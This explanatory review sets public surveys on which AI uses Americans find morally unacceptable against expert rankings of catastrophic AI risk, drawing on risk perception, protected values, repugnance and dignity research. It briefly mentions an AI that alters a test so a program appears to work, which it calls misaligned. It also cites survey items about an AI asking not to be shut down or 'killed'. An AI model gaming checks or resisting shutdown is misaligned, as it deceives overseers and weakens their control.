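# Which AI uses the public finds morally unacceptable, and how that differs from expert rankings of AI risk

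## Judging a use wrong and judging a risk large

In polls and rating studies, members of the public say which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) they find morally unacceptable. In expert surveys, specialists estimate which dangers from AI could do the most harm. Their answers look quite different. Most people reject the idea of a romance with an AI robot, but few experts list it as a grave risk. Experts put a race between AI developers, in which companies or states release unsafe systems for fear of falling behind, near the top of their lists. A race is not a use of AI, so pollsters could not sensibly ask people to approve of it.

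### Two measurements

An acceptability rating is a respondent's judgment of how right or wrong a given use of AI is. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, used a typical version. They described 100 things that people might do with AI or to it, such as letting it determine criminal sentences or deleting a personal AI that asks not to be "killed". The romance with a robot is on the list. Each participant saw twelve items and rated each from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Just before that, participants had ticked which of five qualities applied to each item: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. So risk was one consideration among five, and a person could call something unnatural and unacceptable while leaving the risk box empty. (Ticking boxes first may also have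 nudged people to judge by those qualities.)

A risk ranking orders dangers by expected harm, which is how bad the outcome would be, weighted by how likely it is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, built one with a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. For each of 24 risks, 272 experts judged the likelihood of five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. If an expert gives a danger a 20% chance of reaching level 5, 30% for level 4, 30% for level 3 and 20% for level 2, its expected severity is 0.2×5 + 0.3×4 + 0.3×3 + 0.2×2, or 3.5. A danger that is certain to reach level 3 scores 3.0 and ranks lower.

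Level 5 is a working definition of catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues' examples are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democratic norms across a civilization. They concede that these harms may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Public judgments of wrongness and expert rankings of risk can differ without either being mistaken. Reading a friend's diary is wrong, but no government would put it on a register of national risks. Earthquakes belong on that register even though it makes no sense to call them wrong. AI romance resembles reading the diary, because whatever is objectionable about it is present in a single case, and even many cases together may never cause a million deaths. The race between AI developers is closer to an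 earthquake, though people do cause it. It consists of many decisions to release a product a little sooner, most of which would look acceptable individually.

Experts can only score harms that the scale covers, and it has no place for a wrong without a victim. The Delphi researchers asked about the welfare of AI systems, but none of their ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. They told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and the experts found this hard. Experts who think robot romance is degrading would have similar trouble scoring it, so they may leave it off a list of grave risks despite their objection. A member of the public who fears an AI race may never be asked about it. Researchers can only tell how much the two groups really disagree by asking both the same question.

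### Alignment, and who counts as an expert

The difference matters in practice because many people who worry about catastrophic risk want laws, and laws need political support. Much of what they want concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A system that is supposed to fix a program but instead alters the test so that the program appears to work is misaligned in a small way. They fear that far more capable systems could do similar things where the stakes are high and people can no longer correct them. Alignment policy means public measures to keep advanced systems on their intended goals and under human control, such as required testing, outside audits and limits on risky training. It covers only part of what experts worry about. For example, Saeri and colleagues' category of dangerous capabilities includes harm from malicious people as well as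 from misaligned systems.

"The public" in this literature usually means an online panel. Eriksson and colleagues recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a platform for research participants, matched the sample to the population on sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after quality checks. The sample gives a reasonable picture of American adults in one year, but it is little evidence about anyone else.

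Depending on the study, "expert" can mean engineers who build AI systems, academics in law or ethics, forecasters, government officials, or people who work full time on AI safety, and these groups disagree with one another. Saeri and colleagues also disclose that some of their panelists may hold positions in organizations with a commercial or policy stake in AI.

### Dread and nuclear power

Lay and expert judgments differed long before AI, most famously on nuclear power. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues, reports how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Three were lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The fourth was a group of professional risk assessors. Participants ordered the items, gave the least risky a 10, and scored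 the others relative to it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

The lay groups agreed on many risks, rating motorcycles and handguns as highly risky and vaccinations and power mowers as relatively safe. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first out of 30 for risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did.

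Slovic's team then examined what each group meant by "risky". They found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores tracked these estimates so closely that risk, to them, more or less meant deaths per year. Lay scores tracked them only moderately, partly because people had disasters in mind. The researchers asked people to estimate deaths in an especially bad year. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and put the odds against it in the coming year at about two million to one.

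The kind of danger mattered too. All four groups rated the items on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of all nine. X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. Ratings for dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The experts rated nuclear power on those qualities much as the other groups did, including on dread, but did not count dread as part of its risk.

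Some of the lay respondents were probably wrong about the size of a nuclear disaster, although Slovic's team acknowledged that the technical figures for reactors were also uncertain inferences about processes nobody fully understood. But an expert in reactor safety has no special authority on whether an uncontrollable danger that people never chose is worse than a familiar one with the same death toll.

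Over thirty years later, Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, still found the public more worried than most radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, and less worried about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. He named trust as one of the conditions for accepting a risk. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he had already argued that well-meant policies may fail if regulators ignore how people think about hazards.

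### Values people refuse to trade

Dread explains little of the objection to romance with robots, since nobody expects it to cause mass deaths. A second line of research deals with objections that do not depend on the size of a harm. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) described values that people resist trading off, especially for money. They proposed that these values come from rules about actions, so people care about whether they take part in something as well as about its consequences.

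*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes how people with protected values respond in practice. Someone with a protected value for forests will say that it is wrong to buy stock in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase changes nothing. The same person will often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. This breaks the arithmetic behind a risk ranking, because if one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average over all respondents is infinite too, whatever the others think.

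Absolute demands can also lead to deaths, which is the main argument against treating them as final. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) argue in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that if a society keeps self-driving cars off the road until they are perfectly safe, thousands of people will die whom safer but imperfect cars would have saved.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred, and his research suggests why the argument that a use would save lives so often fails to persuade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having a significance that rules out comparison with ordinary goods, so that even making the comparison is offensive. The researchers tested this with a story about a hospital director named Robert. In one version, Robert can spend a million dollars on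 a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he has one liver and must choose between two dying boys. The 228 participants rated his decision, and the researchers combined their answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert chose the hospital's budget over Johnny and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. When he had to choose between the two boys, it averaged about 3.8 either way. Readers thought better of Robert if he agonized over which boy to save, but worse of him if he agonized over the money. Even when he chose Johnny over the money, outrage averaged 3.43 if he decided slowly and 1.51 if he decided quickly. By the same logic, an analyst who carefully weighs human dignity against efficiency and sides with dignity may get little credit for the care.

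Researchers disagree about how firm these values are. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or raising children's IQ through genetic engineering. On average, 57% said that an act was never acceptable, however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of benefits that might justify it, they could do so in about half the cases, but abandoned the absolute answer in only about one case in ten. In later experiments, the refusals weakened when the violation was small or unlikely. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, likewise concluded that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. However, Tanner and Medin, in a 2004 paper also called *Protected Values*, found that changes of wording influenced people with few protected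 values but not those with strong ones.

### Purity and repugnance

Moral foundations theory, which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with Jesse Graham and others, is an attempt to list the things people will hold sacred, which neither Baron nor Tetlock sets out to do. It holds that people judge right and wrong through intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which each culture develops in its own way. Purity covers the feeling that some acts defile or degrade a person. Haidt's best-known test cases are stories he wrote to contain no harm, such as one about a family that cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. Many people call this wrong but struggle to say who suffers. In American samples, conservatives give purity more weight than liberals do.

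The psychologist Kurt Gray and others object that people who condemn such acts do see a victim, perhaps the soul or society, so purity is a form of perceived harm. If they are right, evidence that an act is harmless might soften a purity objection, whereas on Haidt's view it should do little. Eriksson and colleagues adopt this tradition's premise that people judge an endless variety of situations by a limited set of principles. Of their five qualities, "unnatural" is the closest to purity, although a person can find something unnatural without finding it disgusting.

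*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) examines what happens when feelings of this kind become law. It defines a repugnant transaction as one that willing parties want to make and others do not want them to make. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60 to 40 to ban the sale of horse meat for human consumption. The ban had nothing to do with safety, and horse meat in pet food apparently stayed legal. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron calls aims like this "moralistic", meaning that people try to impose them on others regardless of their true interests. He thinks voting encourages such aims because a vote does so little for the voter's own interests.

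Roth's most awkward example is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which customers pay to throw a person with dwarfism. A French performer who earned his living this way fought the local bans and lost in 1995, when France's highest administrative court ruled that the practice affronted human dignity. He then argued to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that dignity consists in having a job, but the committee sided with France.

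Roth argues that repugnance constrains a market as firmly as a missing technology does, and that calculating the gains from trade won't remove it. But repugnance changes over time. Many people once found lending at interest and life insurance repugnant, while slaves were traded openly. It is also hard to predict. Many places ban dwarf tossing, yet wife carrying has a world championship. Selling a kidney is illegal in the United States, but surgeons who arranged kidney swaps between incompatible donors and patients met no such revulsion. Roth's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) presents a study by Simon Friis and James Riley of which jobs Americans don't want machines to do.

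Roth also warns that some people appeal to repugnance to recruit allies who would do nothing for their real cause. Life insurers, for example, lobby against investors who buy the policies of dying people, often arguing that it is ghoulish to profit from a death. He points out that companies that sell annuities also do better when their customers die early.

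## What surveys show people reject

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults whether various uses of AI were always, sometimes or never morally acceptable. It had 20 uses on its list and put ten of them, picked at random, to each person. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) is a useful baseline, because most later pollsters have asked slightly different questions. These are twelve of the 20 results:

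| Use of AI | Never acceptable | Sometimes or always | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating deepfakes in journalism | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Impersonating someone's voice or appearance | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Creating persuasive political propaganda | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Genetically engineering human embryos | 55% | 21% | 23% |
| Determining college admissions | 54% | 26% | 19% |
| Assisting judges with court verdicts | 49% | 28% | 23% |
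| Monitoring citizens for signs of dissent | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Re-creating the voices and personalities of the dead | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Evaluating job applications | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Simulating conversation for lonely people | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Matching people on dating apps | 18% | 59% | 24% |
| Detecting and reporting illegal content | 15% | 68% | 17% |

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person. Fakery takes the top two places and propaganda the third, so part of this list may reflect what people disliked before AI. YouGov did not ask whether it is acceptable to impersonate someone or write propaganda without AI. Few people object to judging or to choosing students as such, so their objection to AI in court verdicts and college admissions must be to the use of AI itself. Almost half of respondents rejected AI in court verdicts, although YouGov asked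 only about AI that would "assist" judges.

Catching illegal content was the only use that more than a fifth of people called always acceptable. At least 17% were unsure about each use. About 500 people judged each use, so the margin of error is around five points and the order of neighboring rows in the table could easily change.

In November 2022, YouGov found that 58% of Americans thought it morally unacceptable for a military robot to be able to decide whether to kill someone, and 21% thought it acceptable. Among current and former military personnel, 37% found it acceptable, compared with only 15% of people whose relatives had served. YouGov also asked whether a person or an AI robot would make the better judge in court, and 56% chose the person and 19% the robot. That question is about competence, so some people who reject AI judges may just expect them to be bad at the job.

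### Bans, roles and final decisions

YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January poll of 1,133 adults, found that 92% would bar publicly available AI tools from generating sexually explicit content of children, and 89% would bar them from generating explicit content of real adults without their consent. Most would also bar them from encouraging self-harm (88%), generating hate speech (84%) and recommending how people should vote (73%). Investment advice was the only one of the 15 uses that more people would allow than bar, by 40% to 35%. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll, repeated several of the questions and got results within four points.

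81% would forbid AI tools from giving instructions for making weapons, the item closest to the dangers that experts rank highly. Even more, 87%, would forbid instructions for making illegal drugs, which are much less likely to cause a catastrophe. YouGov did not specify the weapons, and some respondents may have thought of guns rather than engineered viruses.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked Americans whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. According to its report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, 66% wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% wanted none in deciding how to govern the country.

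Most people accepted AI for tasks that involve large amounts of data. Pew Research Center found that 74% saw some role for AI in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing medicines. Most (61%) would also let it help identify criminal suspects, but only 33% would let it help select a jury. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85% saw a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. Views on using AI in matters of love differed little by education, and majorities at every level opposed it.

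Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole, so keeping a human in the loop, which companies and governments often offer as the answer to such worries, would satisfy only a minority in either case.

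In June 2026, YouGov asked people what they would let AI do without human review, and 65% said they definitely would not let it fly a plane they were on. Another 57% would not let it drive their family on the highway, and 55% would not let it decide whether they got a job. These refusals may be mostly about safety or fairness, but that explanation fits parents' answers less well. Among parents, 69% definitely would not let AI be their child's main friend or companion, more than the 60% who would not let it watch the child when they could not. Meanwhile, 10% of all adults, and 18% of those under 30, said they had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot.

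People also dislike AI in creative work, though less strongly. *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Ray, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which most Americans viewed AI in ads negatively. They were more accepting when it supported creativity than when it replaced people's images and voices. *From political speeches to songs* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a Pew survey that asked people to imagine learning that AI had contributed to works such as a speech, a song, a painting or a news article. Reactions to all seven scenarios leaned negative, but many people had no opinion either way.

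### A hundred uses on one scale

Each of these polls covers a handful of uses chosen by the pollster, and none can show what the rejected uses have in common. Eriksson and colleagues tried to find out. They began with 113 uses suggested by AI researchers and cut the list to 88 for a pilot study, in which 120 Americans judged the uses on twelve possible moral considerations. The five considerations that best predicted acceptability became the tick-boxes in the main study. To address the main weakness of YouGov's list, the researchers dropped items that would be wrong with or without AI, such as cheating in school. They then wrote new ones to reach 100, half about people's private lives and half about organizations.

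Survey respondents found it least acceptable to let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons (an average of 1.31 out of 7), followed by conventional bombs and missiles (1.34). They also gave low ratings to a robot delivering a baby (1.75), merging a pet with AI to make it smarter (1.77) and AI determining criminal sentences without human review (1.85). They rated thanking an AI assistant highest (6.01), ahead of using AI for help with office tasks (5.88) and grocery orders (5.74).

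A romance with an AI robot scored 1.89, little more than half a point above a nuclear launch decision, even though the launch could kill millions and the romance concerns a single household. The scale ends at "completely unacceptable", so it cannot show how much worse one unacceptable use is than another. Participants distinguished the two more clearly in the tick-boxes, where 94% called the launch decision risky, against 42% for the romance, and 97% called the romance unnatural, against 62% for the launch. Only about 70 people rated each use, so small differences between averages mean very little.

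Spiritual guidance from AI scored 3.03, which is mild disapproval and slightly better than medical advice without a professional (2.98). In Pew's survey, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about God. These results are compatible because Eriksson and colleagues asked how acceptable it is for someone to rely on AI in this way, and a person can believe AI should have no role in religion without blaming those who consult it.

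### Predicting a rating

The researchers turned the ticks into a formula. For each use they took the share of participants who ticked each box, a number between 0 and 1, and found the weights that best reproduced the average ratings. For uses in people's private lives the result was:

rating = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability

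Take emotional support from AI during a personal crisis. Of the participants, 37% called it risky, 62% beneficial, 4% dishonest, 58% unnatural and 20% bad for accountability. The formula gives 3.90 − 1.04(0.37) + 2.72(0.62) − 1.16(0.04) − 1.59(0.58) − 0.11(0.20), or about 4.21. The actual average was 4.25. The same sum for three other personal uses gives the following:

| Personal use | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability | Predicted | Actual |
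|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support in a crisis | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
| Spiritual guidance | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| Romance with an AI robot | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Letting AI decide one's vote | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2.63 | 2.11 |

The formula puts emotional support 2.31 points above romance. Few participants saw much benefit in robot romance, which accounts for 1.39 of those points. They also found it more unnatural, which accounts for another 0.62. Risk contributes only 0.05 because they saw the two as almost equally risky.

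For voting, the formula overestimates acceptability by half a point. Perhaps people feel that only they should cast their vote, which none of the five factors covers. This explanation is shaky, though, because the formula slightly underestimates the acceptability of letting AI choose one's career, which is also a personal decision.

For uses by organizations, benefit has a smaller weight (1.05), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Reduced accountability (−0.99), risk (−1.64), dishonesty (−2.27) and unnaturalness (−2.62) all count for more. With these weights and a starting value of 5.92, the prediction for a nuclear launch decision is 1.34, which is almost exactly right. Risk lowers the prediction by 1.54 points and unnaturalness lowers it by 1.62. Even for a use this dangerous, the sense that a machine shouldn't be doing it seems to matter about as much as the danger.

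These close matches slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted its weights to the same uses it predicts. To test it properly, they left out one use, fitted a formula to the other 99, predicted the missing rating, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings from one use to another, compared with 69.6% using risk and benefit alone. A company or regulator that weighed only risks against benefits would therefore anticipate much of the public's disapproval but would still be surprised fairly often.

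The list includes twenty ways of treating AI systems. Participants approved of courtesy toward AI, but also of shutting down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). They strongly rejected feeding a system false data to bias its results (1.50) and forcing it to work beyond its safety limits (1.61). In 2025 the researchers called this mixture a paradox. In the journal version, published in 2026, Eriksson and colleagues argue that it is consistent because people are judging human conduct, and see deceit and coercion as wrong in themselves but switching off a machine as a legitimate use of control. Risk may also be a simpler reason for rejecting the safety-limits item, which 93% of participants ticked as risky.

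### Averages, and people who tick the boxes that suit them

The 91.4% figure applies to average ratings, and individual ratings are much harder to predict. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025) likewise found that acceptance of particular uses varies with gender, occupation, education and knowledge of AI. In YouGov's January 2026 poll, 70% of women and 56% of men said AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures.

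The bigger worry is that the same people both chose the descriptions and gave the ratings. Someone who hates the idea of a robot nanny may tick "risky", "unnatural" and "dishonest" because of that feeling, and then rate the nanny a 1. The ticks would accurately predict the rating without having caused it.

To check for this, the researchers split the participants for each use into those who found it acceptable and those who did not, and compared what each group had ticked. The two groups broadly agreed about which uses were riskier, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat less about which were unnatural (0.55) and very little about which were beneficial (0.20). People may therefore often see a benefit in a use because they already approve of it, which is a problem because benefit has the largest weight in the formula for personal uses.

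The researchers then averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, giving each group equal weight, so that a use would not look risky merely because more people disliked it. With these averages, the formula explained 46.6% of the variation. This stricter test probably understates how far the qualities drive the judgments, because very few people accept uses such as AI nuclear launches, and an average of their ticks is mostly noise. The true figure probably lies between 46.6% and 91.4%.

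### Whether experience brings acceptance

People who have used AI more also tend to accept more uses of it. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, the correlation between a person's general experience with AI and their acceptance was a modest 0.22. People with experience of a specific use were also more likely to accept that use, and this link was stronger for personal uses (a median correlation of 0.34) than for organizational ones (0.21). The uses people had the most experience with were also the ones they rated highest. The researchers suggest a feedback loop, in which people adopt uses they find acceptable, get used to them, and accept them still more. They estimate that changed perceptions account for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance, as when people who have tried a use find it more beneficial and less unnatural.

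People choose most of their experiences, so a single survey can't show whether experience with an AI use makes people accept it or whether people who already accept it are more likely to try it. Hardly anybody in the sample had been in a relationship with a robot, and those who try it will mostly be people who didn't mind the idea. Organizational uses provide slightly better evidence because customers don't choose whether a company answers them with a chatbot, although companies may be quicker to automate what customers will tolerate.

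People who use AI can be far more willing than non-users to accept a particular use of it. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 69% of parents who used AI at least daily would definitely or probably let it tutor their child in core subjects, compared with 14% of parents who never used it. Among all adults, 52% of those who used AI at least daily said the same about letting it negotiate a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it.

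The public has become less friendly to AI as its use has spread, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experience with AI were the main influence on people's attitudes. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In the Rutgers data, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Among daily users, 48% were worried, about the same share as among everyone else.

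Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that even young adults' views were more negative than positive, despite growing use of chatbots. According to Pew figures in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% think AI will hurt society.

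These trends concern AI in general, while the correlations concern particular uses, so both can hold at once. Someone may like having AI help with email and still resent its effect on the job market. Using AI also isn't always voluntary. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. It is unclear whether today's objections will fade as people get used to the technology.

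### "Concerned", "opposed" and "never acceptable"

In August 2023, a week after its poll on the morality of AI, YouGov asked how concerned people were about 15 possible uses and effects of AI. At least two-thirds were somewhat or very concerned about every one of them. In the first poll, the share answering "never acceptable" had ranged from 15% to 63%. The moral question is better at separating one use from another because people can worry about almost anything, but have to rule out every exception to call something never acceptable.

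Concern and moral objection nearly coincide on some subjects. For political propaganda, 55% were very concerned and 57% said it was never acceptable. The two measures differ more on jobs. Half were very concerned that AI would replace human workers, but when YouGov asked about automating factory jobs in November 2022, only 14% said it was never morally acceptable, and 47% said it sometimes was. Eriksson and colleagues' participants rated replacing a worker because an AI does the job more efficiently at 3.68, close to the neutral 4. By 2026, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Many Americans evidently fear losing work to machines without thinking that employers who automate do something wrong, so jobs would rank near the top of the public's concerns but somewhere in the middle of its moral objections.

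How much concern about AI a survey finds depends partly on the answer options it offers. Quinnipiac found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked respondents to weigh concern against excitement and found 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally concerned and excited, and 9% more excited than concerned. The two results are compatible, since people who feel both equally are also concerned.

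Polls on military AI are hard to compare over time. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 58% were against a robot that decides whether to kill. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. The gap may reflect differences in the questions and methods rather than softening opposition, because a system that selects targets can leave the decision to fire to a person, and Quinnipiac phoned a random sample while YouGov surveyed an online panel. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 57% definitely would not let AI choose targets and fire without human review.

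The age pattern differs too. In 2022, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to accept the killer robot (32% against 13%). In 2026, the youngest adults opposed AI targeting by 69% to 24%, while the oldest narrowly supported it. Young people may have turned against the technology or the military in between, or the questions may have brought different things to mind, but these polls cannot show which. YouGov (2026) also found in March that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools.

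The polls closest to alignment policy cover the pace of AI development and human control of AI, but they do not measure whether people think any use of AI is wrong. A person could want much slower development and have no objection to AI judges. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, presents a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organization. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow the development of AI without stopping it.

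Much of the moral disapproval disappears when surveys ask about AI as a whole. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 adults who rated AI from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). The most common answer was the midpoint, chosen by 39%, while 36% leaned toward immoral and 25% toward moral. Those who chose the midpoint could have been torn, had no view, or found the question strange. They might well have rejected an AI judge or an AI lover outright, so surveys have to ask about specific uses to find out what the public considers unacceptable.

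Nearly all of this evidence is American, which is a serious limitation. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, but people in those countries might still find AI clergy or AI sentencing just as offensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite a German study of 71 AI scenarios in which perceived benefits shaped people's evaluations more than perceived risks did, which fits their own result for personal uses. They have not tested their formula outside the United States, and they expect that people elsewhere may weight the five qualities differently.

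## Purity, dignity and sacredness in objections to AI

In Eriksson and colleagues' study, 97% of participants ticked "unnatural" for a romance with an AI robot, but that label covers several objections. Some people may feel disgust at the idea, others may think it degrades love, and some may just find it strange.

Someone with a purity objection to robot romance thinks that people who date robots degrade themselves, whether or not anyone is hurt. Someone with a dignity objection thinks that a use of AI treats people as less than persons. For example, they might think the state degrades defendants by having an AI judge them. People can hold either kind of objection as a sacred value, so the strength of an objection doesn't reveal which kind it is.

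### Lovers, companions and the dead

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, sets out the Catholic Church's objection to intimate AI. It starts from the belief that intelligence is an essential part of how God made humans in his image. LaPresse's *Holy See* (2025), a news agency report, quotes the note as saying that AI cannot "replicate moral discernment" or establish authentic relationships. On this view, a chatbot's professed love is counterfeit. The note also condemns using AI to deceive people in relationships, including sexual ones.

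Most of the public seems to object to the robot romance for reasons other than dishonesty. Only 26% of Eriksson and colleagues' participants called it dishonest, presumably because the human lover knows the partner is a robot.

Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, suggest another way to understand the discomfort. They start from a model in which people expect each kind of relationship to serve some of four functions: care, fair exchange, hierarchy and mating. In earlier research, for example, Americans thought siblings should care for each other a great deal, keep little account of favors and never mate. Such expectations predicted which acts people would condemn within a relationship better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

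An AI lover poorly fits what people expect of a romantic partner. If it has no feelings, as Reinecke and colleagues assume, it has no needs for the human to meet, and any payment benefits the company behind it. People might therefore object because the relationship is one-sided, without feeling disgust. Reinecke and colleagues propose experiments to measure such expectations but have no data yet on whether people judge AI lovers this way.

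Koverola and colleagues (2020) measured disgust in *Moral Psychology of Sex Robots*. In two experiments, 172 and 260 people read versions of a story about a customer at a brothel. They condemned paying for a sex robot less harshly than paying for a human sex worker, especially if the customer was married. People more easily disgusted by germs tended to condemn sex with the human more harshly, but not sex with the robot. This counts against the idea that people literally see robots as contaminating, though an act can seem defiling for other reasons, and findings about paid sex may not apply to romantic relationships with robots.

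Simulations of the dead, which 44% of Americans told YouGov were never acceptable, raise an unusual dignity objection because the dead person can no longer suffer. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) imagine a simulation of a grandmother that starts recommending a food delivery service to her grandchild. Many people would say the company has wronged the grandmother, even though she will never know about the advertisements. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to get consent from both the person whose data they use and the people who will talk to the simulation.

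### Machines that judge and kill

Dignity objections are easier to state when a machine has power over someone who did not choose it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* repeats Pope Francis's warning that algorithms must not exclude compassion, mercy and the hope that people can change. On this view, defendants are entitled to face someone who could show them mercy, even if a machine could predict perfectly whether they will reoffend. A 1978 French data protection act included a related idea, barring courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality.

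Members of the public make a similar distinction, though not a sharp one. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 153 people considered using AI to check compliance with moral rules and 149 considered using it to make moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 in the first group and 34.5 in the second, with wide disagreement within both. In their written reasons, 52% of the group considering moral decisions said such matters need humans because they involve emotion, subjectivity and complexity, compared with 33% of the other group. Some people cited AI's lack of ulterior motives as an advantage, in 35% of the answers about compliance and 18% of those about decisions.

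People who have reason to distrust human judges may most value a machine's lack of motives. Bonnefon and colleagues review evidence that groups at risk of biased human decisions are often the least opposed to letting machines decide. They also report that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they don't think the machine intends it. A defendant who expects contempt from a judge might find it more dignified to have a program decide the case.

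The popes have made the most prominent recent statements of the dignity objection to autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. The US Catholic bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), quotes his main argument that moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. "Otherwise irreversible" could also cover decisions outside war, such as withdrawing life support. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Pope Francis said in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, and both popes argue that handing such decisions to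 algorithms degrades human dignity.

Leo also argues that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because attackers no longer see the faces of the people they attack. Evidence that these weapons make wars rarer would refute this prediction without affecting his argument about conscience.

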